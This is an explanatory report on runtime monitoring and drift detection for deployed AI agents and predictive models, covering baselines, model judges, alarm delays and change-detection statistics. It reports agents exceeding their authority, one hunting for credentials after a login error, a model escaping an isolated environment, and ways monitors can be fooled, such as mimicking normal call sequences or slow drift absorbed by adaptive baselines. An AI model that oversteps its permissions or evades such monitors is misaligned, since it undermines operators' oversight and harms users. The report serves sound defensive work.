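# Runtime monitoring and anomaly detection for deployed AI systems: detecting drift after the fact and preventing it

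## What runtime monitoring is, and what it means to detect a problem late

Runtime monitoring means checking an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions while the system is in use, and raising an alarm when they depart from a baseline (a record or description of normal behaviour) or break a rule. Operators apply it to predictive models and to AI agents. A predictive model takes in data and returns a number or a label, such as a hospital risk score that estimates from blood tests and vital signs how likely a patient is to deteriorate. An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account, sometimes for hours. Operators usually worry that a risk score's predictions will slowly get worse, and that an agent will do something nobody allowed.

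Developers also test their systems before release, but *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is not enough. The study, for the US standards institute NIST, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. Tests take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce everything that real users do. The same input can also produce different outputs, so tests cover only a sample of what the system might do. Some models can detect that they are being tested and may behave differently otherwise. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's experience, some failures appear only when a model meets the full range of real use, however long it was tested beforehand.

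Testing still has a large advantage, because the tester usually knows the right answer and a mistake hurts nobody. A monitor works on live cases, where the right answer often comes late, costs money to obtain or never comes.

### What a monitor can observe

Inputs and outputs are the easiest to record and are available immediately. With an agent, a monitor can also record each tool call, including the command, its details, and the result. Resource use is a cruder signal, but a task that suddenly takes ten times its normal computing time is worth investigating. Later outcomes are the most informative signal but the slowest to arrive. For example, it may take days after the score to learn whether a patient deteriorated. Sheahan's method uses users' replies as an earlier substitute, with a reasoning model checking them for signs that something went wrong. Some developers also monitor the model's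 internal activity. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, OpenAI uses probes to examine patterns in that activity, alongside automated reviewers that assess conversations and tool use.

A monitor cannot check a rule that depends on information it does not receive. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sends reports outside a company. If the record omits the destination, the monitor cannot distinguish a permitted report from a forbidden one. The source of the information also matters, because an agent's statement that someone approved an action is not evidence that they did.

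Giving a monitor more information can also make it perform worse. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a second model checks many of the agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this checker sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's commentary. The system removes the commentary so that the agent can't talk the checker into a bad decision. When the developers put the commentary and tool results back in, the checker did worse on a test set of agents exceeding their instructions.

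### Three kinds of drift

Drift is a lasting change in a system's inputs, in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, or in the system's own behaviour.

Input drift is a change in the cases that reach the system. For example, a bank might train a loan model mostly on applicants in their forties, then run an advertising campaign that brings in students. Income and debt may still predict repayment in the same way, but the model now scores many applicants of a kind that was rare in its training data.

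Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and outputs, so that the same input now has a different correct answer. For example, a spam filter learns that poor spelling indicates a fraudulent email. Fraudsters then start to spell correctly, and well-spelled messages, which used to be safe, are now often fraudulent.

The system's behaviour can also change while its environment stays the same. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) describes a coding agent told not to delete anything outside one folder. The agent's memory stores the instruction imprecisely and later returns it as "clean up irrelevant files". *Agent Drift* (2026) describes a milder case, in which a financial analysis agent shifts from the language of risk to the language of opportunity without being told to. That example comes from projected cases, so it illustrates the idea but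 doesn't show how often this happens.

Detecting each of the three requires different evidence. Input drift shows up in the inputs immediately and may do no harm. A change in the input-output relation can leave both inputs and outputs looking unchanged, in which case only the correct answers, when they arrive, reveal it. A change in behaviour shows up in outputs or actions, if someone kept a record of the earlier ones. Official usage is looser. In a 2025 request for comment on medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration treated data drift, concept drift and model drift as names for the same thing.

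### Anomalies and policy violations

An anomaly is behaviour that is unusual relative to the baseline, and it isn't necessarily wrong. A policy violation is behaviour that breaks a stated rule. Either can occur without the other, and the table shows the four combinations for a coding agent.

| | Unusual (an anomaly) | Usual (not an anomaly) |
|---|---|---|
| **Breaks a rule** | The agent deletes a live customer database for the first time | The agent regularly borrows a password meant for another task |
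| **Breaks no rule** | The agent reads ten times its normal number of files, because the user asked for a yearly audit | The agent edits a file in its own project and runs the tests |

A detector that looks only for unusual behaviour flags both entries in the left-hand column, including the harmless audit, and misses the borrowed password.

Cases in the top right cell have been observed. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment that ran agents four times on each task and counted how often they overstepped their authority. (Its "drift" is a policy violation in the terms used here.) Among tasks where an agent overstepped at least once, it did so in about 83–86% of the four runs on average. Selecting tasks this way guarantees a figure of at least 25%, but the result is far higher. An operator who built a baseline from such runs would record the overstep as normal.

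Individual violations can look ordinary too. Anthropic's developers describe an agent that met a login error and, without asking, began searching the computer's settings for other credentials. Each step resembles competent troubleshooting. It is a violation because the user never authorised it, and a monitor can recognise that only if somebody has settled what the user did authorise. Chetan Arora, who directs education in software systems and cybersecurity at Monash University, similarly argues in The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash* that a monitor is only as good as the boundary it checks against, and that many organisations have never written theirs down. Arora also warns of agents whose powers grow gradually, so that no single moment looks like an incident.

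### From onset to containment

Five points in time describe how late a detection is.

1. Onset: the problem begins, whether or not anyone could know it.
2. First available signal: data that could reveal the problem exist for the first time.
3. Alarm: the monitor flags the problem.
4. Human review: a person examines the alarm and decides whether it is real.
5. Containment: someone stops the problem from doing further harm, for example by pausing the system, withdrawing its access or restoring an earlier version.

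Suppose an agent starts to break a rule 20 times an hour. The alarm comes after 3 hours, the review takes 1 hour, and the team needs another 30 minutes to contain the problem. Over those 4.5 hours, the agent breaks the rule 90 times: 60 before the alarm, 20 during the review and 10 during containment. Even if the monitor had raised the alarm immediately, there would have been 30 violations, because review and containment would still have taken an hour and a half.

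A better monitor using the same data could have prevented only the violations that occurred after usable data first appeared. If that was 2 hours after onset, no monitor using those data could have prevented 40 of the 60 early violations, and the monitor's slowness accounts for the other 20. To prevent the 40, the operator would have to collect different data or block the actions before they happen.

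Real intervals vary widely. The Tribune reported that when an OpenAI model reached the live internet from an isolated environment in September 2026, the company's monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began the review three minutes later. OpenAI then paused part of its training. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone caught it. The last stage can also fail because of a lack of preparation. A participant in workshops held by Rao and colleagues said it was unclear what the plan is once a monitor has found an anomaly.

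### Blocking monitors and after-the-fact monitors

A blocking monitor must approve an action before it takes effect. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the usual sequence. The agent proposes a tool call, and the monitor suspends it, works out what state the system would be in after the call, and checks that state against the policy. If the state breaks the policy, the monitor blocks the call and sends the agent an explanation so the agent can try another way. Otherwise the call goes ahead.

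An after-the-fact monitor examines actions once they have taken effect. Most logging tools are monitors of this kind. *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026) points out that they collect data for later inspection and do not alter what the agent does during the run (one task, from start to finish). OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents is quicker, reviewing interactions within 30 minutes of their completion, as SecurityBrief New Zealand reported in March 2026. Because the 30 minutes start when the interaction ends, the alarm for a harmful action in the first minute of a four-hour session could come almost four and a half hours later if the monitor reviews the session only as a whole.

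Ferrando distinguishes the two types by whether the monitor holds the action while it decides, so speed alone does not turn one into the other. A verdict that arrives one second after an email is sent comes too late to stop that email, although it may help stop the next one. Ferrando also separates attempts from effects. A blocked attempt has no effect on the outside world, but it should still be recorded, and a run of blocked attempts may be the first sign of a larger problem.

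Every blocking check takes time and computing power, and some checks stop harmless work. Claude Code therefore skips the second model's check for read-only tools and edits inside the user's project, and uses it only for riskier actions such as shell commands and web requests. Blocking monitors also miss some violations. Anthropic's checker missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The sample is small, but at that rate about 15 of the 90 violations in the example above would still have taken effect.

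### The main preventive measures

Operators have other ways to prevent harm or limit it, and most of them use several together.

- Limited permissions: the agent receives only the tools, files and credentials that its task requires.
- Staged release: a new version goes to a small group of users first, and to more as the results stay good.
- Approval before action: a person or a blocking monitor must agree to each risky step.
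- Rollback: the operator returns the system to an earlier state or version.

Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of the permission requests they see. In an experiment for the company, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. 13.6% refused it, while the automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so people with something to lose might be more careful. But the testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which suggests that fatigue partly explains the low rate.

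Rollback happens after the first harm, so it can prevent only later harm. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) also explains that restoring the agent's own state does not undo the changes it made elsewhere. Someone has to reverse or compensate for each of those changes separately, and some actions, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger, cannot be reversed.

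### How to measure a monitor

The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a monitor flags. For Claude Code's checker, it was 0.4% on a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. Precision is the share of alarms that are real violations, and it can be poor even when the false positive rate is very low. Suppose the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are real violations, is one in 1,000. Then 100,000 actions include 100 violations, and a checker that misses 17% of them catches 83. With a false positive rate of 0.4%, the same checker also flags about 400 of the 99,900 harmless actions, so only about one in six of its alarms is real.

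Low precision also delays the response to real problems, because people have to sort the alarms. Srikumar and Nguyen compare this with cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false. In the example above, each hour that a real alarm waits for review adds 20 violations.

Detection delay is the time, or the number of runs, between the start of a problem and the alarm. In the example, it is 3 hours. An operator can usually shorten the delay by making the monitor more sensitive, but this causes more false alarms. The delay is harder to measure than to define, because someone must first establish when the problem began, often by going back through old records. Gradual drift may have no sharp beginning, in which case the delay depends on what the operator took as the baseline and how large a departure from it should count. Participants in the NIST workshops named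 both baselines and thresholds among the things that monitoring still lacks.

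## How a monitor decides what normal behaviour is

An operator can define normal behaviour for a monitor by giving it a sample of past behaviour, a profile learned from logs, a written specification of what is allowed, or a written policy that a second model applies. Samples and profiles describe what a system usually does, while specifications and policies describe what it is allowed to do. This difference largely determines what each approach catches or misses.

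### A reference sample and a distance measure

The statistical approach comes from computer security. In *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), Dorothy Denning proposed keeping a profile of each user's activity, such as the number of failed logins, the time between logins and the computing time used. Denning assumed that exploiting a system's weakness requires using the system abnormally. A person guessing passwords, for example, produces many more failed logins than usual. With this approach, the operator doesn't need to know the weakness in advance.

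One of Denning's tests takes the mean and standard deviation of past values and flags any new value more than d standard deviations from the mean. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that at most 1/d² of values fall that far from the mean, whatever the shape of the distribution. With d = 4, that limit is 6.25%. The true share can be much lower (about 0.006% for a bell curve), and the guarantee holds only while behaviour stays the same.

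Monitors of AI systems often compare whole samples instead of single values. The operator stores inputs or actions from a period that went well, and the monitor summarises both these and recent ones as distributions, then calculates a single number for the difference. A common choice is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages the two distributions and measures how far each lies from that average. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and, with logarithms to base 2, 1 when they have nothing in common. Suppose 70% of an agent's tool calls used to be file reads, 20% file writes and 10% emails, and the shares are now 50%, 20% and 30%. The share of emails has tripled, but the divergence is only about 0.05. To judge whether that is unusual, the operator needs to know how much the divergence varies in ordinary weeks.

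For this approach, the operator needs a trustworthy reference period and must decide what to measure. It catches changes that affect many cases at once. If a hospital laboratory starts to report blood glucose in millimoles per litre instead of milligrams per decilitre, every value falls by a factor of about 18, and a monitor on the inputs of a risk score will detect the change within hours. But the approach misses anything the operator didn't measure. It also misses harmful acts too rare to change the totals, such as a single call that deletes a database among 10,000 tool calls, which changes the mix of calls by a hundredth of a percentage point.

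### A profile learned from logs

A profile can also record the order of events. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) applied this idea to system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open or read a file. Their main test case was sendmail, a mail program with wide powers over the computer. They ran it on 112 artificial messages, which produced over 1.5 million system calls, and recorded which calls followed which within a short window. With a window of six, about 1,500 entries described all of this behaviour, and almost no new patterns appeared after about the first 3,000 calls.

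Each new log was scored by the share of its patterns that were missing from the database. Other common programs differed from sendmail by about 5–32%. An attack that could give a local user full control of the machine scored 4.1%, and another successful attack, which abused an old mail alias, scored only 0.3%. A forwarding loop between two mail accounts, which was a harmless configuration error, scored 1.8%. It scored six times as high as the alias attack because the score measures how unfamiliar the behaviour is, not how much damage it does.

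The same method works on an agent's tool calls. Suppose an agent prepares reports for a company, and the log contains two normal runs:

- search, read, write, email
- search, read, read, write, email

Slide a window of three along each run and write down, for every call, which calls came next and which came one step later.

| Call | Next call | Call after that |
|---|---|---|
| search | read | read, write |
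| read | read, write | write, email |
| write | email | none |
| email | none | none |

Now a user asks the agent to reread the report before sending it. The agent's calls are search, read, write, read, email, which give seven pairs to check, four of neighbouring calls and three of calls two steps apart. Four of the seven are missing from the table. The agent has never read directly after writing or emailed directly after reading, and the pairs read–read and write–email have never appeared two steps apart. The monitor therefore reports a 57% mismatch, even though the work is permitted and rather careful.

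In another run, the agent reads two payroll files, writes a summary and emails it to a stranger. The calls are search, read, read, write, email. All seven pairs are in the table, so the mismatch is zero, although the company forbids sending payroll data outside. The method doesn't use the details of each call, and only the file names and the email address distinguish this leak from a routine report. Forrest and colleagues expected to miss intruders using someone else's account, and attacks in which the privileged program makes only its usual calls. Later researchers showed that attackers can also disguise an intrusion by building it from normal sequences.

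Newer systems for agents therefore learn the content of calls as well as their order. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) collects logs during a staging phase, when users give the agent only valid tasks. From these logs it builds a graph of permitted steps, in which one tool may follow another only if it did so in at least one recorded run. It also learns which inputs each tool normally receives, and can generalise a list of colleagues' addresses to "any address at this company". That constraint would stop the payroll email if every recipient during staging was a colleague. If the agent also sent legitimate reports to outside clients, the constraint would have to be looser, and the leak might pass.

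*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) likewise checks the order of an agent's calls first and their content second. In one example, an agent directs patients to hospital departments. If it sends someone with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, the order of the calls is familiar but the department doesn't match the symptom. The system learns from past runs which department fits which symptom, for instance that knee pain and arm pain lead to orthopaedics.

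A learned profile needs enough logs to cover legitimate behaviour, and someone has to make sure those logs are clean. The profile catches new combinations of steps that nobody thought to forbid, but misses violations that resemble the recorded runs in every respect it covers. *AgentGuardian* checks each tool call as the agent makes it, but *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of log analysis with language models, describes anomaly detection in practice as usually reactive, meaning that it flags abnormal patterns in logs of past events.

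### A written specification of what is allowed

A specification replaces the record of past behaviour with rules that ordinary code can check. The idea is as old as learned profiles. Forrest and colleagues contrasted their work with earlier work by Fink, Levitt and Ko, who wrote out the operations that a privileged program was allowed to perform. For an airline's customer-service agent, a rule might require the code to confirm that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it. The monitor needs no history to apply this rule, so it works from the first day, and repeated violations do not make it less reliable.

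Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, studied how many requirements code can enforce for three agents, which handle customer service, an in-car voice assistant and medical records. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant requirements, or 74%. Nearly all of those 93 needed only simple checks, such as comparing two fields before a call goes ahead. The enforceable share was 86% for the first two agents and 60% for the medical one, whose requirements a language model had written for the study. The figures may therefore reflect how the requirements were written as much as the tasks.

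The remaining requirements concern tone (such as staying neutral), forbid invented information, prescribe a sequence for the conversation, or need common sense. Under one rule, for example, the agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and what counts as asking is hard to define in code. The developers could block the compensation tool until the customer types the exact word "compensation", which code can check, but this would turn away a customer who asks for "my money back".

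Specifications don't cover what their writers failed to foresee. They also fail when the monitor lacks the information needed to judge an action, as in Ferrando's example of the missing destination. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes actions that are technically valid and approved by the user but break company policy because of information recorded elsewhere. For instance, a user might ask an agent to share a file with a client when only the legal department's system shows that the file is confidential. Wu and Gong propose giving the monitor a model of the organisation's data, so that it can work out what an action would change before allowing it.

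### A model that judges behaviour against a written policy

For rules that need interpretation, operators can give a language model the policy and a record of the agent's behaviour and ask whether the agent complied. According to *LPG* (2026), the model has to read a possibly long document, find the clauses that apply, and base its verdict on them. When the policy changes, the operator can edit the text without retraining the model.

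A model judge can catch a familiar action done for a forbidden purpose. In the payroll case, it could read the file names, the address and the user's request together. On a set of attacks that mostly depended on intent, *AgentTrust* (2026) reports 48% accuracy for fixed rules and about 84–85% for model judges.

When a language model judges an agent's behaviour against a written policy, its verdict can depend on how the policy is worded. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, kept the agent's behaviour fixed and changed only the wording of the policy. Three people certified that each rewording meant the same as the original. One kind of rewording moved the exceptions from the middle of the text to the start. Across four small models of the type companies use as judges, these rewordings reversed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond those that changed when the researchers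 repeated the same question. Between 18% and 43% of all the reversals were in clear cases, where the human labels agreed.

The judges' verdicts did depend on what the policy said. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict version with a lenient one, 32–71% of verdicts changed, almost all towards "safe". Rewording the policy without changing its meaning caused no extra reversals in a larger model, although 31% of the reversals it did make were on clear cases. Better models thus seem to reduce the problem without removing it. An operator who edits a policy for readability should still rerun old cases to see whether the verdicts have changed.

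### Vague and unwritten boundaries

Specifications and judges depend on someone having decided what is allowed, and often nobody has. Hong and colleagues examined 80 benchmarks, or standard tests, for the safety and security of agents. In 61%, the developers gave the agent no safety rules, and in another 24% they gave only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" without saying what that covers. Only 9% contained rules specific enough that someone could check a record of the agent's actions against them. Anyone building a monitor for most of these benchmarks would have to guess which actions are allowed, though benchmarks reflect what researchers care about, and companies may write better rules for their own products.

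Guesses about what counts as normal behaviour can conflict. In one benchmark for sales agents, Hong and colleagues found two nearly identical questions about whether a potential customer was worth pursuing. The agent was expected to refuse one on privacy grounds and answer the other, and no single rule fits both labels. In another benchmark, an agent's behaviour counts as unsafe if it follows instructions too rigidly and ignores what the user meant. Hong and colleagues dispute this, because an agent that updates medical records should perhaps follow its instructions to the letter.

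People disagree too, even with a policy in front of them. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared several automatic evaluators with human judgements of customer-service agents. On policy compliance, the evaluators' agreement scores ranged from 0.595 to 0.672, lower than the 0.688 an evaluator would have scored by answering "compliant" every time. Giving the best evaluator the full policy document lowered its score to 0.460. The human annotators agreed with one another in only 65–74% of cases, and their labels converged only after the researchers narrowed the question to outcomes. With reference labels this uncertain, some of the evaluators' apparent errors may be reasonable readings of an unclear rule.

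Operators can look for unclear rules before they deploy a monitor. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) measures a policy's ambiguity by how much different stakeholders would disagree about whether concrete actions comply with it. To compare two versions of a policy, a model writes short scenarios that satisfy one version and violate the other. The same method would suit an agent's rules. If five managers split three to two on whether an agent may use a password it found in a shared folder, the rule needs clarifying, because changing the monitor's threshold won't resolve the disagreement.

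### Does unusual mean harmful?

Where no clear rule exists, a monitor may rely on Denning's premise and treat unusual behaviour as a sign of harm. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson examined that premise in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They wanted to know why operators of real networks seldom used machine learning for anomaly detection, even though researchers published so much on it.

Sommer and Paxson argued that machine learning is good at recognising things that resemble its examples. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary messages. An anomaly detector has examples only of normal activity and has to treat everything else as suspicious, which works only if the examples cover nearly all normal activity. Network traffic varies too much for that, so the detector keeps flagging harmless activity it hasn't seen before. An analyst has to spend time on each false alarm,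 whereas a bad recommendation in an online shop does almost no harm. An alarm also shows only that something differs from past activity. The analyst still has to work out whether the difference matters, a problem they called the semantic gap.

The argument has become stronger for general-purpose agents. Forrest and colleagues thought their method worked because a program's code is fixed, so its system calls come at fixed places. An agent instead chooses each step based on the request and what it has just read, so two users with the same goal can get quite different runs.

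*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which studies agents that employees install without permission, shows how ordinary a violation can look. It compares an agent with a "behavioural twin" that runs the same script, with the same pattern of connections, but contacts a different remote service. A detector that looks only at behaviour must flag both or neither. To tell them apart, it must identify the service each one contacts, and to decide whether the agent is allowed, it also needs the company's policy.

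The argument is weaker for agents with a narrow job. Liu and colleagues tested their system on a company's vulnerability-detection agent, which always worked through five stages. In one test attack, a hidden instruction made the agent write its report before verifying its findings. That order was both unusual and wrong, because the report is useless unless the findings are verified first. In a workflow this rigid, the usual order is close to an unwritten rule. Sommer and Paxson themselves advised researchers to narrow what a detector has to look for.

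Agents also leave better evidence than network traffic, because their logs can include the user's request in plain language, which helps a reviewer interpret an alarm. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, points out that some behaviour is abnormal only relative to the task or the safety requirements. Monitors for such cases keep this context and usually ask a language model to judge the behaviour. But a monitor that does this is largely applying a policy rather than looking for anomalies. Anomaly detection remains useful for finding cases that no rule covers, provided a person or another check then decides what they mean.

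### A separate baseline for each goal

One reply to Sommer and Paxson is to compare an agent's behaviour only with its usual behaviour when pursuing the same goal. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), which describes a framework developed at the bank Barclays, proposes a "goal-conditioned baseline" for this. For each of the agent's goals, the monitor keeps a separate record of how often each type of event occurs, which tools the agent uses, and in what order. It could then treat reading 300 files as normal for a yearly audit but strange for a password reset.

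The monitor then compares recent behaviour with the baseline for the current goal. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence for sequences of events and the Mann-Whitney test for quantities such as response time. The Mann-Whitney test checks whether values in one sample tend to be higher than those in another. If the agent announces a new goal, the monitor adopts a new baseline only when the change fits both the agent's behaviour and information from outside the agent, because otherwise an agent could excuse any behaviour by renaming its task.

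MI9 treats drift as a risk factor and leaves policy violations to separate rules. If a trading agent starts taking positions of unusual size while its stated goal remains the same, the system increases monitoring and limits the size of new positions until a person reviews the activity. A separate component tracks required sequences of events and handles rules such as one requiring a manager to approve a bank transfer within 60 seconds.

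This design works well for permitted work that looks new only because the task has changed, but it helps much less with forbidden work that looks familiar. In the payroll example, "prepare and send a report" is the right goal, and the sequence of calls fits it exactly. MI9's published test used behaviour records that a language model wrote for 1,033 invented scenarios, not records from real agents, and another model from the same family assessed the results. The reported detection rate of 99.8% covers the whole framework, including its explicit rules, so it doesn't show how much the separate baselines contributed.

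### Cold start

When a monitor keeps a separate baseline for each goal, every additional goal leaves less data per baseline. An operator with 1,000 recorded runs and 50 goals has an average of 20 runs per baseline. Having too little data to establish what is normal is called the cold-start problem.

Suppose a legitimate kind of behaviour occurs in 1% of runs. The chance that it never appears in the first 100 runs is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If an agent has 50 such behaviours, about 18 of them will not have appeared after 100 runs, and each will look like an anomaly when it first occurs. After 300 runs, the expected number still unseen is between two and three. Problems in this early period are also hard to notice, because the monitor has no reliable record of earlier behaviour to compare them with.

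MI9 borrows a baseline from a similar goal if there is one, which works only as well as the two goals match. Otherwise the monitor starts with cautious thresholds, refines them as data accumulate, and relies on general anomaly detection in the meantime. Another option is to produce the data deliberately. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, collected normal behaviour both by exercising as many of a program's functions as they could and by recording real use. Artificial tasks can be run before launch, but they cover only what the testers thought of. Recordings of real use also include behaviour the testers did not expect, some of which may be misconduct.

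For AI agents, the cold start can recur when the underlying model is updated. The new version may solve the same tasks with different tools or in a different order, so the old baseline no longer describes it. The operator must then either accept a burst of alarms or collect a new baseline just when a fault in the new version is most likely to be recorded as normal. Written rules don't have this weakness, which is a good reason to have at least a few in place from the start.

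### Baselines that already contain faults

Abaev and colleagues assume that nothing improper happens during the staging phase, since the profile would otherwise record it as normal. They suggest dropping rare inputs from the profile or having staff review them. Dropping rare inputs removes isolated accidents, but not improper behaviour that happens often. For example, if an agent borrows a password in 85% of runs of a certain task and performs a legitimate yearly audit in 0.1% of all runs, a frequency limit of 1% deletes the audit from the profile and keeps the borrowed password.

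Predictive models have the same problem. If a sensor was already reading too low when the operator collected the reference sample, the monitor will not flag the fault but will raise an alarm when someone repairs it.

More data of the same kind will not reveal such a fault, because the new data contain it too. The operator needs an independent standard, such as a written rule, a set of cases with known correct answers, or a person who reads a random selection of the supposedly normal runs. That selection should include common behaviour, because a review of only rare cases would miss the borrowed password.

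### Baselines that adapt

A fixed baseline becomes outdated as users, tasks and seasons change, so the monitor raises more and more false alarms. Many systems therefore update the baseline continuously. According to Forrest and colleagues, user profiles in early intrusion detection typically adapted slowly in this way, so the monitor flagged only abrupt changes. But the baseline can adapt to a harmful change as readily as to a harmless one.

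A common method is the exponential average. With a weight of 0.1, each day's baseline is 90% of the previous day's baseline plus 10% of that day's value. Suppose the behaviour moves by 0.1 standard deviations a day in the same direction, and the monitor raises an alarm when a day's value is 3 standard deviations from the previous day's baseline. The table leaves out random noise and gives all values in standard deviations.

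| Day | Behaviour | Adapting baseline | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 30 | 3.0 | 2.04 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 1.0 |

Each day the update closes a tenth of the gap, and the drift adds 0.1. Once the gap reaches 1, these amounts are equal and the gap stops growing. In general, the gap settles at the daily drift divided by the weight. It therefore never reaches the threshold of 3, even though behaviour has moved by 10 standard deviations after 100 days. A baseline fixed at the start would have triggered the alarm on day 30.

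Real data are noisy, and with ordinary daily noise of 1 standard deviation, the value would cross the threshold on about one day in 40. The next day's reading would usually be normal, so a busy team could easily dismiss these alarms as false.

A smaller weight helps. At 0.02, the gap would settle at 5 and the alarm would come on day 46, but the monitor would also take longer to adapt to legitimate changes. A simple safeguard is to keep the original baseline and regularly compare the adapting one with it. In the example, the two would differ by 9 standard deviations by day 100. Someone would still have to decide whether the change was an improvement, a harmless shift or a fault, because the size of the difference doesn't distinguish them.

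## Mathematical results on how late an alarm comes and how often it is false

A small or gradual change rarely shows in a single observation, so a monitor has to add up weak evidence from many observations. Since the 1950s, statisticians have worked out how to do this well and have proved a limit on how quickly any such monitor can react. Bayes' rule, an older result, gives the fraction of alarms that will be real.

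### Adding up evidence: the CUSUM procedure

In the 1920s, Walter Shewhart proposed plotting each measurement from a factory on a chart and raising an alarm when one fell outside fixed limits. This rule ignores all earlier measurements, which can make it very slow to detect small changes (Veeravalli and Banerjee, *Quickest Change Detection*, 2012). In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed keeping a running total of the evidence instead, a method known as CUSUM, for "cumulative sum".

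CUSUM needs two probabilities for every possible observation x: p(x), its probability under normal behaviour, and q(x), its probability after the change that the operator wants to detect. After each observation, the monitor updates its sum S:

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + ln(q(xₙ)/p(xₙ))), starting from S₀ = 0

It raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. The logarithm is positive if the observation is more likely after the change and negative if more likely before. The sum can't fall below zero, because otherwise a long period of good behaviour would push it far down and hide a later problem.

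Suppose that one in 1,000 of an agent's runs normally breaks a rule, and the operator wants to notice a rise to two in 1,000. Each violation then adds ln(2), or about 0.69, to the sum, and each clean run subtracts about 0.001, so about 690 clean runs cancel one violation. The sum keeps returning to zero while violations come 1,000 runs apart on average, but tends to climb once they come 500 runs apart. With a threshold of 6, nine violations in quick succession trigger the alarm, and so does a longer period with slightly too many.

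The monitor has to store only the current sum, so the memory and computing time per observation never grow. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, think this probably explains much of the method's popularity.

### The least possible delay

Any monitor can react quickly if its operator accepts enough false alarms, so a fair comparison of delays holds the rate of false alarms fixed. The usual measure is the average run length, written here as g, which is the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. ("Run" in this phrase is the statistician's word. In the examples each observation happens to be one run of an agent, so g counts those.)

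Gary Lorden, a mathematician at Caltech, published the first worst-case theory of the problem in 1971. According to Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, much of Lorden's early work on detecting changes came from collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Lorden measured delay by its average in the least favourable case, with the change coming at the worst moment and after the worst possible series of observations. For large g, no procedure with an average run length of at least g can have a worst-case delay much below

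ln(g) / D

and CUSUM achieves this. In 1986 George Moustakides proved the stronger result that CUSUM has the smallest worst-case delay for every value of g.

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between behaviour after and before the change. It is the average of ln(q(x)/p(x)) over observations made after the change:

D = Σ q(x) ln(q(x)/p(x))

D is zero if the two kinds of behaviour are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. Itkin (2026) explains the bound intuitively in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*. Each observation after the change adds D units of evidence on average, and keeping false alarms as rare as one in g requires about ln(g) units, so the alarm takes about ln(g)/D observations.

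When each run either breaks a rule or doesn't, with probability p before the change and q after it, the formula becomes

D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The table applies it to two changes, with g set to one million runs.

| Violations per 1,000 runs | D per run | ln(g)/D | Violations in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | 0.00039 | about 36,000 runs | 71 |
| From 1 to 10 | 0.0141 | about 980 runs | 10 |

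The second change causes five times as many violations as the first, but the monitor detects it 36 times sooner, so fewer violations occur before the alarm. Small changes therefore do much of their harm before anyone can detect them.

### How good the formula is at realistic values

For a g of one million, these delays are too long. As *A Note on Online Change Point Detection* (2020) points out, the classical results are almost all asymptotic, meaning that they become accurate only as g grows without limit. Moustakides (2008), in *Sequential change detection revisited*, gives formulas for CUSUM that hold at any threshold h, for an idealised signal in which evidence accumulates smoothly:

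g = (eʰ − h − 1) / D

worst-case delay = (h − 1 + e⁻ʰ) / D

With g at one million, detecting the rise from 1 to 2 violations per 1,000 runs requires a threshold of about 6. The delay is about 13,000 runs, during which 26 violations occur. For the rise from 1 to 10, the threshold is about 9.6 and the delay is about 610 runs, during which 6 violations occur. Real violations arrive one at a time rather than smoothly, which changes the delays by less than a tenth.

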